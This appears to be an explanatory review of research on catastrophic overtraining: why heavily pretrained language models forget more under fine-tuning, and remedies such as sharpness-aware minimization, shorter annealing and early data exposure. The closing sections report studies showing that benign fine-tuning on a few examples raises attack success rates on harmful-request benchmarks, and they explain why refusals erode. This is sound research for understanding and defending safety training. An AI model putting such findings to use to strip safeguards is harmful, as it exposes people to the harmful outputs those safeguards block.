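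The base models were improving at the same time, so the perplexity of the noisy models followed a U-shaped curve. Perplexity fell at first because pretraining improved the model faster than it increased the damage from noise. Past the inflection point, the damage grew faster than the model improved, and perplexity rose. With more noise, the inflection point came earlier.

Noise contains nothing for a model to learn, so this result can't come from a conflict between old and new data. Fine-tuning makes more structured changes, and Springer and colleagues tested it on ten datasets that included math, code, question answering and classification. They first kept the learning rate fixed, which roughly fixed how far the weights moved, because in their models that distance was approximately proportional to the learning rate and didn't depend on the length of pretraining. As with noise, perplexity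 increased more in models that had been pretrained longer, and at high enough learning rates the final perplexity fell and then rose as pretraining got longer. The loss on the fine-tuning task sometimes followed the same pattern.

Developers normally tune the learning rate, which could hide the problem if models with more pretraining can learn the new task in smaller steps. Springer and colleagues therefore gave each model the learning rate that worked best on the new task. With more pretraining, perplexity on web text still eventually got worse for four of the six datasets they highlighted (math, code and two classification tasks). Performance on the new task itself eventually got worse for two, both classification tasks.

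If the best learning rate for fine-tuning falls quickly as pretraining gets longer, the model avoids the damage, but if it stays the same, both old and new abilities suffer. Using a learning rate below the best one delays the damage, but the model then learns the new task less well.

### More features to damage

Springer and colleagues also analyzed a simple linear network to show how sensitivity could grow. The correct output for an input x is y = Ax, and the network computes W₁W₂x, where W₁ and W₂ are d × d matrices. The pretraining loss is the squared difference between W₁W₂ and A, summed over all entries. A can be split into d features, whose strengths are its singular values σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d. Earlier work had shown that such a network learns the features roughly one at a time, strongest first, if its weights start very small. After it has learned n features, the remaining loss is the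 sum of σᵢ² over the rest.

Now add independent noise with variance γ² to every entry of both matrices. Learning feature n removes σ_n² from the loss. But each matrix then contains a component of size √σ_n, which multiplies the noise in the other matrix and adds dγ²σ_n to the expected loss. With two matrices, the net change from learning the feature is

2dγ²σ_n − σ_n² = (2dγ² − σ_n) σ_n

This is negative, meaning the loss falls, only if the feature is stronger than 2dγ². In an invented example, suppose 2dγ² = 0.5 and the first three features have strengths 3, 1 and 0.4. Learning them changes the noisy model's loss by −7.5, −0.5 and +0.04, so the third feature makes the model slightly worse. Without noise, it would have lowered the loss by 0.16. More noise raises the threshold, so the inflection point comes earlier.

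The theory assumes that the fine-tuning task has the same features as pretraining but with different strengths, τ_n instead of σ_n. Fine-tuning moves each learned feature to its new strength but leaves unlearned features at zero. After fine-tuning, feature n adds (τ_n − σ_n)² to the pretraining loss if the model had learned it and σ_n² if it hadn't. The more features the model learns in pretraining, the more of them fine-tuning can damage. If τ_n is more than twice σ_n, fine-tuning raises the pretraining loss by more than learning the feature had lowered it.

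Penalizing movement away from the pretrained model reduces the harm. With a penalty of strength λ, the feature ends at (τ_n + λσ_n)/(1 + λ). Suppose σ_n = 1 and τ_n = 2.5. Without a penalty, the feature moves to 2.5, which gives a loss of 2.25 on the old task and zero on the new one. With λ = 1, it stops at 1.75, and the loss is about 0.56 on each task. Springer and colleagues proved that a stronger penalty generally delays the inflection point and worsens performance on the new task.

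"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" describes catastrophic overtraining as inevitable without a regularization penalty, but this holds only if the new task needs the later features to be much stronger than pretraining made them. It isn't clear that instruction tuning meets this condition. The features in the theoretical model also don't interact, unlike those in a transformer. The theory shows one way the effect can arise, and the experiments are better evidence that it does.

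### The role of curvature

A more general explanation looks at the shape of the loss around the pretrained weights. Let θ be those weights and δ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. For a small change, the pretraining loss is approximately

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of the pretraining loss and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Near the end of pretraining, g is usually small, so we can drop the middle term. Writing κ for the curvature in the direction of the change, which is uᵀHu for u = δ/‖δ‖, gives

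added loss ≈ ½ ‖δ‖² κ

The added loss is half the squared size of the change times the curvature in its direction. For random noise with standard deviation λ on every weight, the gradient term averages to zero, and Springer and colleagues derived an expected loss increase of ½λ² Tr H, where the trace Tr H is the sum of the curvatures along all the axes of the weight space.

The table shows an invented example with three checkpoints of one model. Pretraining lowers the loss from 3.70 to 3.50 to 3.45, while the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning rises from 3 to 10 to 30. Each row gives the pretraining loss after the weights change by a given squared distance.

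| Squared change in the weights | Short pretraining (curvature 3) | Medium pretraining (curvature 10) | Long pretraining (curvature 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 3.70 | 3.50 | 3.45 |
| 0.002 | 3.70 | 3.51 | 3.48 |
| 0.01 | 3.72 | 3.55 | 3.60 |
| 0.06 | 3.79 | 3.80 | 4.35 |

The longest-pretrained checkpoint is the best base model and remains the best after a very small change. The medium checkpoint matches it at a squared change of 0.005. At 0.01, the longest-pretrained checkpoint's loss has risen by 0.15 and the medium checkpoint's by only 0.05, so the medium checkpoint is better. At 0.06, even the checkpoint with the least pretraining is slightly ahead.

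Springer and colleagues compared this formula's predictions with the measured loss of three of their small models, pretrained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens. The predictions were accurate for small changes to the weights, but for large changes, whether from noise or from fine-tuning on news articles, the actual loss was substantially higher than predicted. Rising curvature therefore explains only part of progressive sensitivity.

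### Is the falling learning rate to blame?

A 2021 result by Jeremy Cohen, Kolter and colleagues may explain why curvature would increase during pretraining, as the curvature account proposes. They showed that when a network trains with a fixed learning rate η, its sharpness (here the largest curvature in any direction) tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there.

Gradient descent with learning rate η can't settle in a region where the curvature is above 2/η. Along a direction with curvature κ, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηκ. If κ is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots and lands farther from the minimum than it started. The limit is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. This result is for gradient descent on the full dataset. Language models train on small batches with optimizers such as AdamW, so the exact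 limit may not apply to them.

Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining to improve the base model, but this also raises the limit on sharpness. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this decay, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining.

The group, from EPFL in Switzerland, estimated sharpness by adding a little noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. Two of the models they studied, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, had a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and a short decay at the end. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat through the constant phase and rose steeply during the decay. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM3-3B, forgetting also jumped when the decay began. Fine-tuning changed the model's internal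 representations by about the same amount for every checkpoint from the constant phase, and by much more for later ones. If extra tokens alone made a model fragile, forgetting and the change in representations should both have risen earlier.

Rofin and colleagues also explained why sharpness would increase forgetting. In single steps of fine-tuning, they found that the change in the model's representations grew roughly in proportion to the step size, while the improvement on the fine-tuning data grew more slowly. A model that takes large steps therefore changes more by the time it reaches a given training loss. Starting from a later, sharper checkpoint had the same effect as raising the fine-tuning learning rate. Four models with a billion weights each scored lower on general benchmarks when fine-tuned to the same training loss with a higher learning rate. Because the models were compared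 at the same training loss, these results don't show which learning rate gives the best assistant.

The researchers' most direct test did not show that learning-rate decay causes sharpness. They continued pretraining SmolLM3-3B for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decay to zero over the second half. Sharpness was similar in the two runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suggest that the run was too short or that their substitute for the original training data distorted it, and do not claim to have proved that decay is the cause.

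Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, provide stronger evidence because they changed the learning rate schedule themselves. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights using several schedules, then fine-tuned each on instructions at the learning rate that worked best for it. Without decay, the base models scored 1.7 points (1B) and 0.8 points (8B) below the best model with decay on standard benchmarks. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above it. The models without decay also ended pretraining in flatter regions of the loss. When Yano and colleagues added a further stage of pretraining on selected data, these models again did best after fine-tuning, by 0.8 and 1.1 points.

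These gains are modest, and the 0.3 points for the smaller model could easily be noise. But they show that the schedule that produces the best base model may not produce the best assistant, as the curvature account predicts. The scores after fine-tuning combine instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness, so they don't show whether the gains come from less forgetting or better learning.

Springer and colleagues' small models are evidence that learning-rate decay is not the whole explanation. All of them ended at a learning rate of zero, yet the ones with more pretraining were more sensitive. Rofin's account could still fit, because a longer run with the same shape of schedule spends more steps at each low learning rate, which gives sharpness more time to rise. A clean test would be to pretrain one model to several token budgets without decay and check whether its sensitivity to noise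 still grew.

Other pretraining settings also affect how well a model can be fine-tuned. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that stronger weight decay during pretraining, which pulls the weights toward zero, produced base models that gained more from fine-tuning, including some that had been worse beforehand. Raghunathan's group has also tried to reduce sharpness directly during pretraining.

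### Does a larger model avoid the problem?

If the inflection point depends only on the number of tokens per weight, a developer could avoid the problem by making the model larger in proportion to the data. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge of the AI company Zyphra tested how much size helps. They studied loss of plasticity, a decline in a model's ability to learn new material, as distinct from forgetting old material.

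Researchers trained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million weights, on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight languages, and measured how quickly its loss fell. More pretraining usually helped the models learn Vietnamese faster at first, but eventually it made all of them slower, and the smaller models slowed sooner.

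For a model with P weights, they estimated that the decline begins after

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Because the exponent is below 1, a model with seven times as many weights can take only about five times as many tokens before the decline begins. The formula gives an onset of about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. This is consistent with what Springer and colleagues found, a decline in OLMo-1B after more than 2 trillion tokens and none in the 7B models at 3 trillion.

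The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The largest model in the fit had 314 million weights, so the 7B estimate extends the line by a factor of more than 20. Two of the eight models, those with 12 and 53 million weights, fell noticeably off the line. The formula does give a testable prediction that the onset for an 8B model is at about 10 trillion tokens, below the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama-3-8B.

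Ordinary pretraining doesn't switch abruptly between languages, so the Zyphra researchers also trained their three smallest models, with 5, 12 and 27 million weights, on a steady mixture of all eight languages. These models lost plasticity too. The 27-million-weight model took 475 billion tokens to become slower at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the start, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated.

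Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a warm-up, so a decaying learning rate can't have caused this loss of plasticity. They looked for a cause inside the networks and found units that were almost inactive, attention heads that spread their attention too widely or too narrowly, and growing weights. None of these consistently correlated with the decline.

The Zyphra models became slower to learn, which seems to conflict with Rofin and colleagues' description of overtrained models as too easy to change. Both could be true of a model whose loss curves steeply, because large steps would destroy old abilities and steps small enough to be safe would make learning slow. Some of the models tested by Springer and colleagues showed both kinds of harm, doing worse on the new task and on web text. But nobody seems to have shown that sharpness accounts for both.

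Another possible explanation is a lack of capacity, which Marek and colleagues found in a very small model. But OLMo-1B was trained on far fewer tokens per weight than that model, and a lack of capacity alone doesn't explain why the fine-tuning learning rate affects forgetting at the same training loss. Capacity and sensitivity may still be related, since a model that stores more information in each weight probably tolerates errors in its weights less well.

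### Replications and exceptions

Other groups have found parts of the same pattern. Rofin and colleagues applied Springer and colleagues' setup to several more models and found that later checkpoints lost more of their general ability when fine-tuned with a high learning rate. This supports progressive sensitivity, though a larger drop doesn't always mean a lower final score, because later checkpoints start with higher scores. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) found that further pretraining of an overtrained model brought diminishing returns. The overtrained models had larger gradients in this second stage, which fits the idea that they start in a steep region of the loss.

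Sensitivity to weight changes also affects quantization, the common practice of rounding a model's weights to fewer bits so that it takes less memory and compute to run. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that heavily pretrained models are harder to fine-tune and quantize as a reason to train small models on fewer tokens per weight.

Longer pretraining doesn't always have this effect. In 2024, Isik and colleagues saw no decline from overtraining when they studied how fine-tuned translation performance scales with pretraining. Springer and colleagues' own image experiments showed no decline on the task being taught. A developer who cares only about one new task may therefore lose nothing by pretraining longer, but one who also needs the model's general abilities has more reason to check whether they decline.

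The way fine-tuning begins also matters. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with a gradual transition. Let J_s be the pretraining loss and J_t the fine-tuning loss. Instead of switching at once from one to the other, they minimized

(1 − α) J_s + α J_t

and raised α steadily from 0 to 1 over the first part of fine-tuning. This requires some pretraining data, or a substitute for it. The extra damage to checkpoints with longer pretraining was smaller than with an abrupt switch. OLMo-1B's decline after 2.3 trillion tokens is therefore not a fixed property of the checkpoint, since the same weights can lose more or less depending on how a developer fine-tunes them.

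## Can pretraining be changed so that later fine-tuning does less damage?

Patil and colleagues found that mixing a constant share of pretraining data into fine-tuning reduced the damage from overtraining, as their gradual switch did. But customers have to apply such remedies themselves, and they usually lack the pretraining data. In three papers from 2026, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and the company DatologyAI tested changes to pretraining itself that were meant to reduce what a model loses in later fine-tuning.

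### Measuring what a model learns and what it forgets

Developers usually choose a pretraining recipe by the base model's loss or benchmark scores, which don't measure how well the model withstands changes to its weights. A single fine-tuning run doesn't measure this either, because a very small learning rate limits forgetting but also limits learning.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each base model many times, with learning rates from one millionth to one hundredth. For each run they recorded the loss on new examples of the fine-tuning task, which measures learning, and the loss on web text like the pretraining data, which measures forgetting. The learning–forgetting frontier consists of the runs that no other run from the same base model beats on both losses.

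Suppose base model A has a loss of 3.45 on web text and base model B has a loss of 3.50. Among the fine-tuning runs that reach a loss of 1.2 on a coding task, the lowest web-text loss is 3.95 for A and 3.60 for B. Web-text loss rose by 0.5 for A and only 0.1 for B, so B forgot 80% less and ended up better on web text despite starting out worse.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Since changes to the weights do more damage where the loss curves steeply, Watts and colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon, tried to lower the curvature with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a 2021 method. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighborhood has a low loss:

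min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε) ]

Here L is the pretraining loss, θ the weights, ε a small change to them and ρ the radius of the neighborhood. Each training step approximates this goal as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current weights θ.
2. Move the weights temporarily uphill by a distance ρ, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to θ and take the training step using the new gradient.

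If H is the matrix of second derivatives, the new gradient is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖. The extra term is large where the loss curves sharply, and it pushes the weights toward flatter regions. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 3.45 and a largest curvature of 30, and another has a loss of 3.50 and a largest curvature of 10. With ρ = 0.1, the worst nearby losses are about 3.60 and 3.55, so the flatter weights have the lower SAM loss.

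A developer can use sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in pretraining without knowing the later fine-tuning task, but SAM may not flatten the loss in the direction that fine-tuning will take. SAM needs two gradients per step, so it roughly doubles training compute.

Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. They did more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. The fine-tuning datasets were StarCoder (code), GSM8K and StackMathQA (math), Tülu-3 (instructions) and MusicPile (music notation).

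SAM gave better frontiers than AdamW across these sizes and datasets. For a model with 60 million weights pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on StarCoder raised the web-text loss by 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW and by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM, or 80% less forgetting at the same fine-tuning loss. The gains were smallest for Tülu-3, probably because it resembles web text the most. SAM's advantage grew with the length of pretraining, as expected if it counteracts progressive sensitivity.

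The SAM base models had a similar or higher pretraining loss, so SAM might help only because it trains more slowly, which would be like stopping pretraining early. Watts and colleagues tested this by comparing base models with the same pretraining loss, and the SAM models still forgot less. On three of the datasets, AdamW models became more fragile as their pretraining loss fell to around 3.43, but SAM models did not.

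The 80% figure is for an AdamW model whose learning rate the researchers chose to minimize pretraining loss. Their other experiments showed that a higher rate also reduces forgetting, so SAM's lead over the best AdamW model is probably smaller.

### Higher learning rates and shorter annealing

A higher learning rate limits how sharp a model can become, so it should give a flatter model without extra computation. For the 60-million-weight models, a peak learning rate of 0.0003 gave the lowest pretraining loss. Raising the rate further kept improving the frontier, even where it made the base model worse. It also reduced the damage from rounding the weights to 4 bits, up to the highest rate tried, which was ten times the best rate for the base model.

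Annealing is the decay of the learning rate at the end of pretraining. Watts and colleagues kept the rate constant after a warm-up, then lowered it to 10% of its peak. The base model was best when annealing took 20% of training, but the frontier on StarCoder was best at 5%, the shortest period they tried. This agrees with Yano and colleagues' results without any annealing.

The evidence that lower curvature explains the reduced forgetting is mixed. SAM and higher peak learning rates reduced the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning. But the curvature formula usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, whereas Springer and colleagues had found that it underestimated the loss for large changes. Watts and colleagues treat the formula as a rough upper limit on forgetting. It was least accurate at the largest token budgets, where SAM helped most, so lower curvature may be only part of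 the explanation.

### Using SAM only at the end

Since annealing seems to matter so much, Watts and colleagues tried using SAM only in that phase. For a 60-million-weight model that spent the last 10% of pretraining on annealing, this kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the compute instead of 100%.

They then tested the idea on OLMo-2-1B, which its developers had pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. They continued training it on 50 billion tokens of selected data, once with AdamW and once with SAM. This late stage, called mid-training, covers a little over 1% of the model's training tokens, so doubling its compute adds little to the total.

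Before fine-tuning, the SAM model averaged 42.9 on ten benchmarks, slightly below the AdamW model's 43.2. At the same fine-tuning loss, the SAM model's average fell by 31% less than the AdamW model's after training on MetaMath (math problems), 22% less on StackMathQA and 35% less on Tülu-3. The researchers write in one place that the SAM model was more robust on all four datasets they tried, but in their conclusion they write that SAM didn't reduce forgetting on MusicPile.

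SAM also reduced the loss from 4-bit quantization by 40%, but most of this reduction came from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The averages for the other nine benchmarks in this table can be calculated from the published scores.

| Model | All ten benchmarks | GSM8K | Other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, full precision | 43.2 | 44.0 | 43.1 |
| SAM, full precision | 42.9 | 42.5 | 43.0 |
| AdamW, 4-bit | 38.9 | 21.6 | 40.8 |
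| SAM, 4-bit | 40.6 | 35.2 | 41.2 |

Without GSM8K, the reduction is about 17%. Each optimizer had only one mid-training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

### Early exposure to the post-training data

SAM protects what a model learned in pretraining. A developer also wants the abilities added in post-training to survive when customers fine-tune the model. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues studied this problem in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026). They pretrained models on web text, post-trained them on a target dataset, and then fine-tuned them on different data, as a customer might. Most of the models had 135 million weights and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens.

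The researchers, also at Carnegie Mellon, introduced the target data earlier by mixing a fraction λ of it into pretraining, where λ = 1 means one full pass. Even at λ = 1, the largest target dataset, 300 million tokens of music notation, made up only about 3% of pretraining.

They then post-trained every model on the music data until its loss stopped improving. The loss on new music examples was nearly the same for every λ, so testing the models at this point would have shown no benefit from early exposure. After fine-tuning on chemistry text, however, models with a higher λ had a lower loss on music. The same pattern appeared with music datasets of 30 million and 150 million tokens.

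The models with a higher λ had also seen more music in total. To control for this, Feng and colleagues gave every model one pass through the music data, with a fraction λ in pretraining and the rest in post-training. A higher λ now made the models worse at music right after post-training but better after the chemistry stage. They conclude that the best split puts some of the music data in each stage. But they also report that the loss after the chemistry stage falls consistently as λ rises, so this split may be a compromise between performance on music before and after the chemistry stage.

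In models with 135 million weights, early exposure improved the tradeoff between retaining the target data and learning a new task in all four pipelines tested, which combined music, chemistry and instruction data. In models with a billion weights, it also improved the tradeoff when the target data was music or Tülu-3. When the target was FLAN, an older instruction dataset, the tradeoff didn't noticeably improve, though the model did retain more of its general ability.

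Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in OLMo-2-7B, a public model whose pretraining they couldn't change. They fine-tuned its instruction-tuned version on chemistry and measured how much it forgot on 50,000 instruction examples. It forgot about four times less on examples that the base model had already predicted well, even among examples that the instruction-tuned model did equally well on. This fits their account, but the examples that the base model predicted well may also differ from the rest in other ways.

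### Why early exposure might help

Feng and colleagues explain the result with the kind of two-layer linear network that Springer and colleagues used, which learns features roughly one at a time, strongest first. They assume three kinds of feature:

- Invariant features have the same strength in every stage.
- Inconsistent features are active in every stage, but post-training needs them to be stronger than pretraining or the customer's task does.
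- Specialized features are active only in the post-training data.

The kind of feature a model uses can determine what it forgets. In an invented example, pretraining has time to learn only one of two features. The inconsistent feature has strength 0.1 in pretraining, 3 in post-training and 0.1 in the customer's task. The specialized feature has strength 4 in post-training and is inactive elsewhere.

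Without early exposure, the specialized feature never appears in pretraining, so the model learns the inconsistent one. If 20% of the pretraining data comes from the post-training set, the specialized feature has an effective strength of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the inconsistent one has 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.68, so the model learns the specialized feature.

In this network, a feature with zero strength at the start of post-training stays at zero, so the model without early exposure can learn the post-training task only by raising the inconsistent feature from 0.1 to 3. The customer's fine-tuning then moves that feature back to 0.1, which adds 2.9² ≈ 8.4 to the squared error on the post-training task. The model with early exposure relies on the specialized feature. The customer's data never activates that feature, so the feature's gradient is zero and the model forgets nothing.

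Fine-tuning makes no change in directions that its data doesn't cover, which protects an ability here but does harm in the feature distortion theory.

Two assumptions in the formal version contradict each other. One makes the specialized feature less than half as strong as the change in the inconsistent feature, while the other requires mixing to make the specialized feature the stronger of the two. The example above drops the first assumption, and the proof seems to work without it if post-training runs long enough. The theory also predicts no forgetting after early exposure, but the real models still forgot some of what they had learned.

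### The finetuner's fallacy

A company with its own data, such as legal filings or clinical notes, usually fine-tunes an existing model to avoid the cost of pretraining. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often not the cheapest choice. Most of the team works at DatologyAI, and Raghunathan and Kolter are coauthors.

In what they call specialized pretraining, the researchers mixed a specialized dataset into pretraining at up to 5% of the tokens, repeating it as needed, and then fine-tuned on the same data. Their main models had 1 billion weights and were pretrained on 200 billion tokens. Each specialized dataset had about 300 million tokens, so at 5%, pretraining repeated it about 33 times. The table compares specialized and ordinary pretraining, both followed by fine-tuning. The last column gives the share of the gap between ordinary 1-billion-weight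 and 3-billion-weight models that specialized pretraining closed for the 1-billion-weight model.

| Data | Reduction in test loss | Reduction in pretraining tokens for the same loss | Gap to the larger model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75-fold | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56-fold | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40-fold | 23% |

The smaller model beat the larger one only on proofs. Accuracy rose by up to 6 points on a multiple-choice version of MATH, a set of competition problems, and by up to 4 points on music theory questions, even though the loss reductions look small.

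Specialized pretraining also reduced forgetting. The two kinds of model had about the same loss on general text before fine-tuning, but the specialized ones already did better on the new data, so fine-tuning changed them less. They also overfitted less, even though they had seen the data many times before. The researchers attribute this to the general text surrounding the specialized examples in pretraining, which they say keeps the model from memorizing them. Replaying 10% general text during fine-tuning improved an ordinary model but still left it worse than a specialized one without replay.

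Whether the data belongs in pretraining depends on three conditions:

- **Similarity to web text.** Smaller models learned to translate English into Japanese after pretraining on varying amounts of Japanese text. The gain from adding translations to pretraining rose from about 2% to 5% as the share of Japanese fell from 10% to 0.1%.
- **Size of the dataset.** With 300 million tokens of music, the gain kept growing with longer pretraining. With 3 or 30 million, it shrank and could turn negative, because the model repeated the data too often. Adding the 30-million-token dataset only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better, but the 3-million-token one still caused severe overfitting.
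- **Length of pretraining.** A 10% share of music was best below about 30 billion tokens, and a 2% share was best beyond 240 billion.

The researchers modeled the test loss after T pretraining tokens as the sum of a training loss and a growing gap between training and test loss:

test loss = A·T^(−b) + C + G·T^c

where b and c are positive, c is below 1, and most of the constants depend on the share of specialized data. After fitting this formula to runs with shares of up to 5%, they correctly predicted that a 10% share would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens. A developer could therefore choose the share after a few short runs.

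Pretraining a 1-billion-weight model costs more than fine-tuning a 3-billion-weight one, but the smaller model is cheaper to use. The researchers estimate that it becomes cheaper overall after processing about 1 trillion tokens. This calculation matters most where the small model is about as good as the large one, which it wasn't in chemistry. It also applies only to companies that can do their own pretraining.

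### Larger models, reinforcement learning and safety

The SAM and early-exposure experiments used models with up to a billion weights, and the specialized pretraining experiments used models with up to 3 billion. Current assistants are much larger. The largest controlled test here, by Yano and colleagues, used a model with 8 billion weights and covered only the learning-rate schedule.

These experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Watts et al. and Feng et al. leave reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, as an open question. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in pretraining. The more problems a base model could solve in at least one of several attempts, the better it generally did after reinforcement learning. Whether reinforcement learning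 changed the model's general abilities depended on the training pipeline.

The three papers also did not test whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests. Tülu-3 includes some safety examples, but Feng and colleagues measured only the loss on the whole mixture. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) comes closer by comparing models that differed in the last data they saw in pretraining but behaved alike after supervised fine-tuning. When the models then went through the same further post-training, some lost more of their refusals than others. The difference also appeared with reinforcement learning. This supports Feng and colleagues' point that models with equal scores after post-training can differ in what they will keep.

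Both methods may protect refusals less well than they protect other abilities. SAM flattens the loss on pretraining text, but a model usually learns to refuse later, in post-training. In Feng and colleagues' theory, a specialized feature survives because the customer's data doesn't activate it. That might hold for a customer who fine-tunes on math problems, but not for one who trains the model to answer harmful requests.

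## Do these accounts explain how easily safety training is undone?

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Xiangyu Qi and others, 2023) reported that fine-tuning on even harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training. A customer who fine-tunes a chat assistant on math problems might therefore find that it refuses fewer harmful requests. Several groups have also shown that people can deliberately remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on a small amount of harmful data. The effect of harmless data is harder to explain, because the data contain no harmful answers to copy.

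### How much safety benign fine-tuning removes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three harmless tasks and tested it on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on chat summaries, to 15.4% after database queries and to 3.3% after GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For another chat model, Gemma 7B, it started at 1.8% and never exceeded 2.9%. But they trained Gemma with a quarter of Llama's learning rate, so Gemma may not be the more robust model.

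Newer models can lose much more. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and with a variant of sharpness-aware minimization. The table gives the ASR on HEx-PHI in percent. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, after full fine-tuning.

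| Model | Alpaca examples | ASR, full fine-tuning | ASR, LoRA | ASR, sharpness-aware | MMLU, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 6.2 | – | – | 68.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 63.3 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 | 71.2 | 44.8 | 68.5 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 7.3 | – | – | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 32.7 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 | 57.9 | 9.1 | 60.3 | 50.6 |

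Full fine-tuning on 100 examples took only 25 training steps. The result was similar with Dolly, another instruction dataset. Extra safety training beforehand brought Llama's ASR to zero, but fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised it again. It rose to 60% when the safety training had used 10,000 refusals, and to 67% when it had used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

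Guo and colleagues describe the damage to general ability as mild by comparison. That is fair for Qwen after 100 examples, but Llama lost almost 14 points on MMLU, and after 5,000 examples it scored 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The learning rate was 2.5 times the one Qi and colleagues had used for Llama-2. A customer would probably reject a model this damaged, so these numbers likely overstate the damage from careful fine-tuning. In a 2025 paper, Minseon Kim and others also attribute much of the loss of safety to aggressive training settings.

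The effect also varies between models trained on the same data. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Max Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a judge model rated answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. (Max Springer, of Princeton, is not the Jacob Springer who led the study of overtraining.) Full fine-tuning on 100 GSM8K problems raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.42, but that of Llama-3.2-3B only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, the Llama model scored 1.10, almost the same as before training, although the paper says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

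The choice of test can affect results as much as the choice of model. In Guo's experiments, the original chat model fulfilled 6–7% of the requests in the HEx-PHI collection but 55% of those in StrongReject. Qi and colleagues left the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) empty in some tests because this generally raises the attack success rate (ASR). Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, report that fine-tuning also makes safety evaluations less consistent. A single ASR is therefore a rough measure, but increases from 6% to 75% are too large to be explained by these differences in testing.

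### Large updates early in training

According to the feature distortion theory, fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data more than those of other inputs. If the theory applies to refusals, fine-tuning on math should do its harm outside math, and smaller updates should do less harm. The first prediction is correct, but it also follows from almost any theory of forgetting.

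The evidence for the second is mixed. LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, preserved refusals far better than full fine-tuning in Guo's experiments. But the LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, and LoRA's advantage shrank with more data. In Max Springer's experiments, LoRA training on 100 math problems left Qwen3-1.7B slightly more harmful (3.63) than full fine-tuning did (3.42).

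The theory's mechanism doesn't apply directly to chat models, because the damage it describes starts with a random new head, and a chat model keeps its old one. Something similar may happen at the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues found that chat models assign very high probability to stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" in ordinary answers. When a model is fine-tuned to write summaries or database queries, which begin with the content itself, the first few tokens of each training example therefore have a high loss and large gradients, so the first updates are large.

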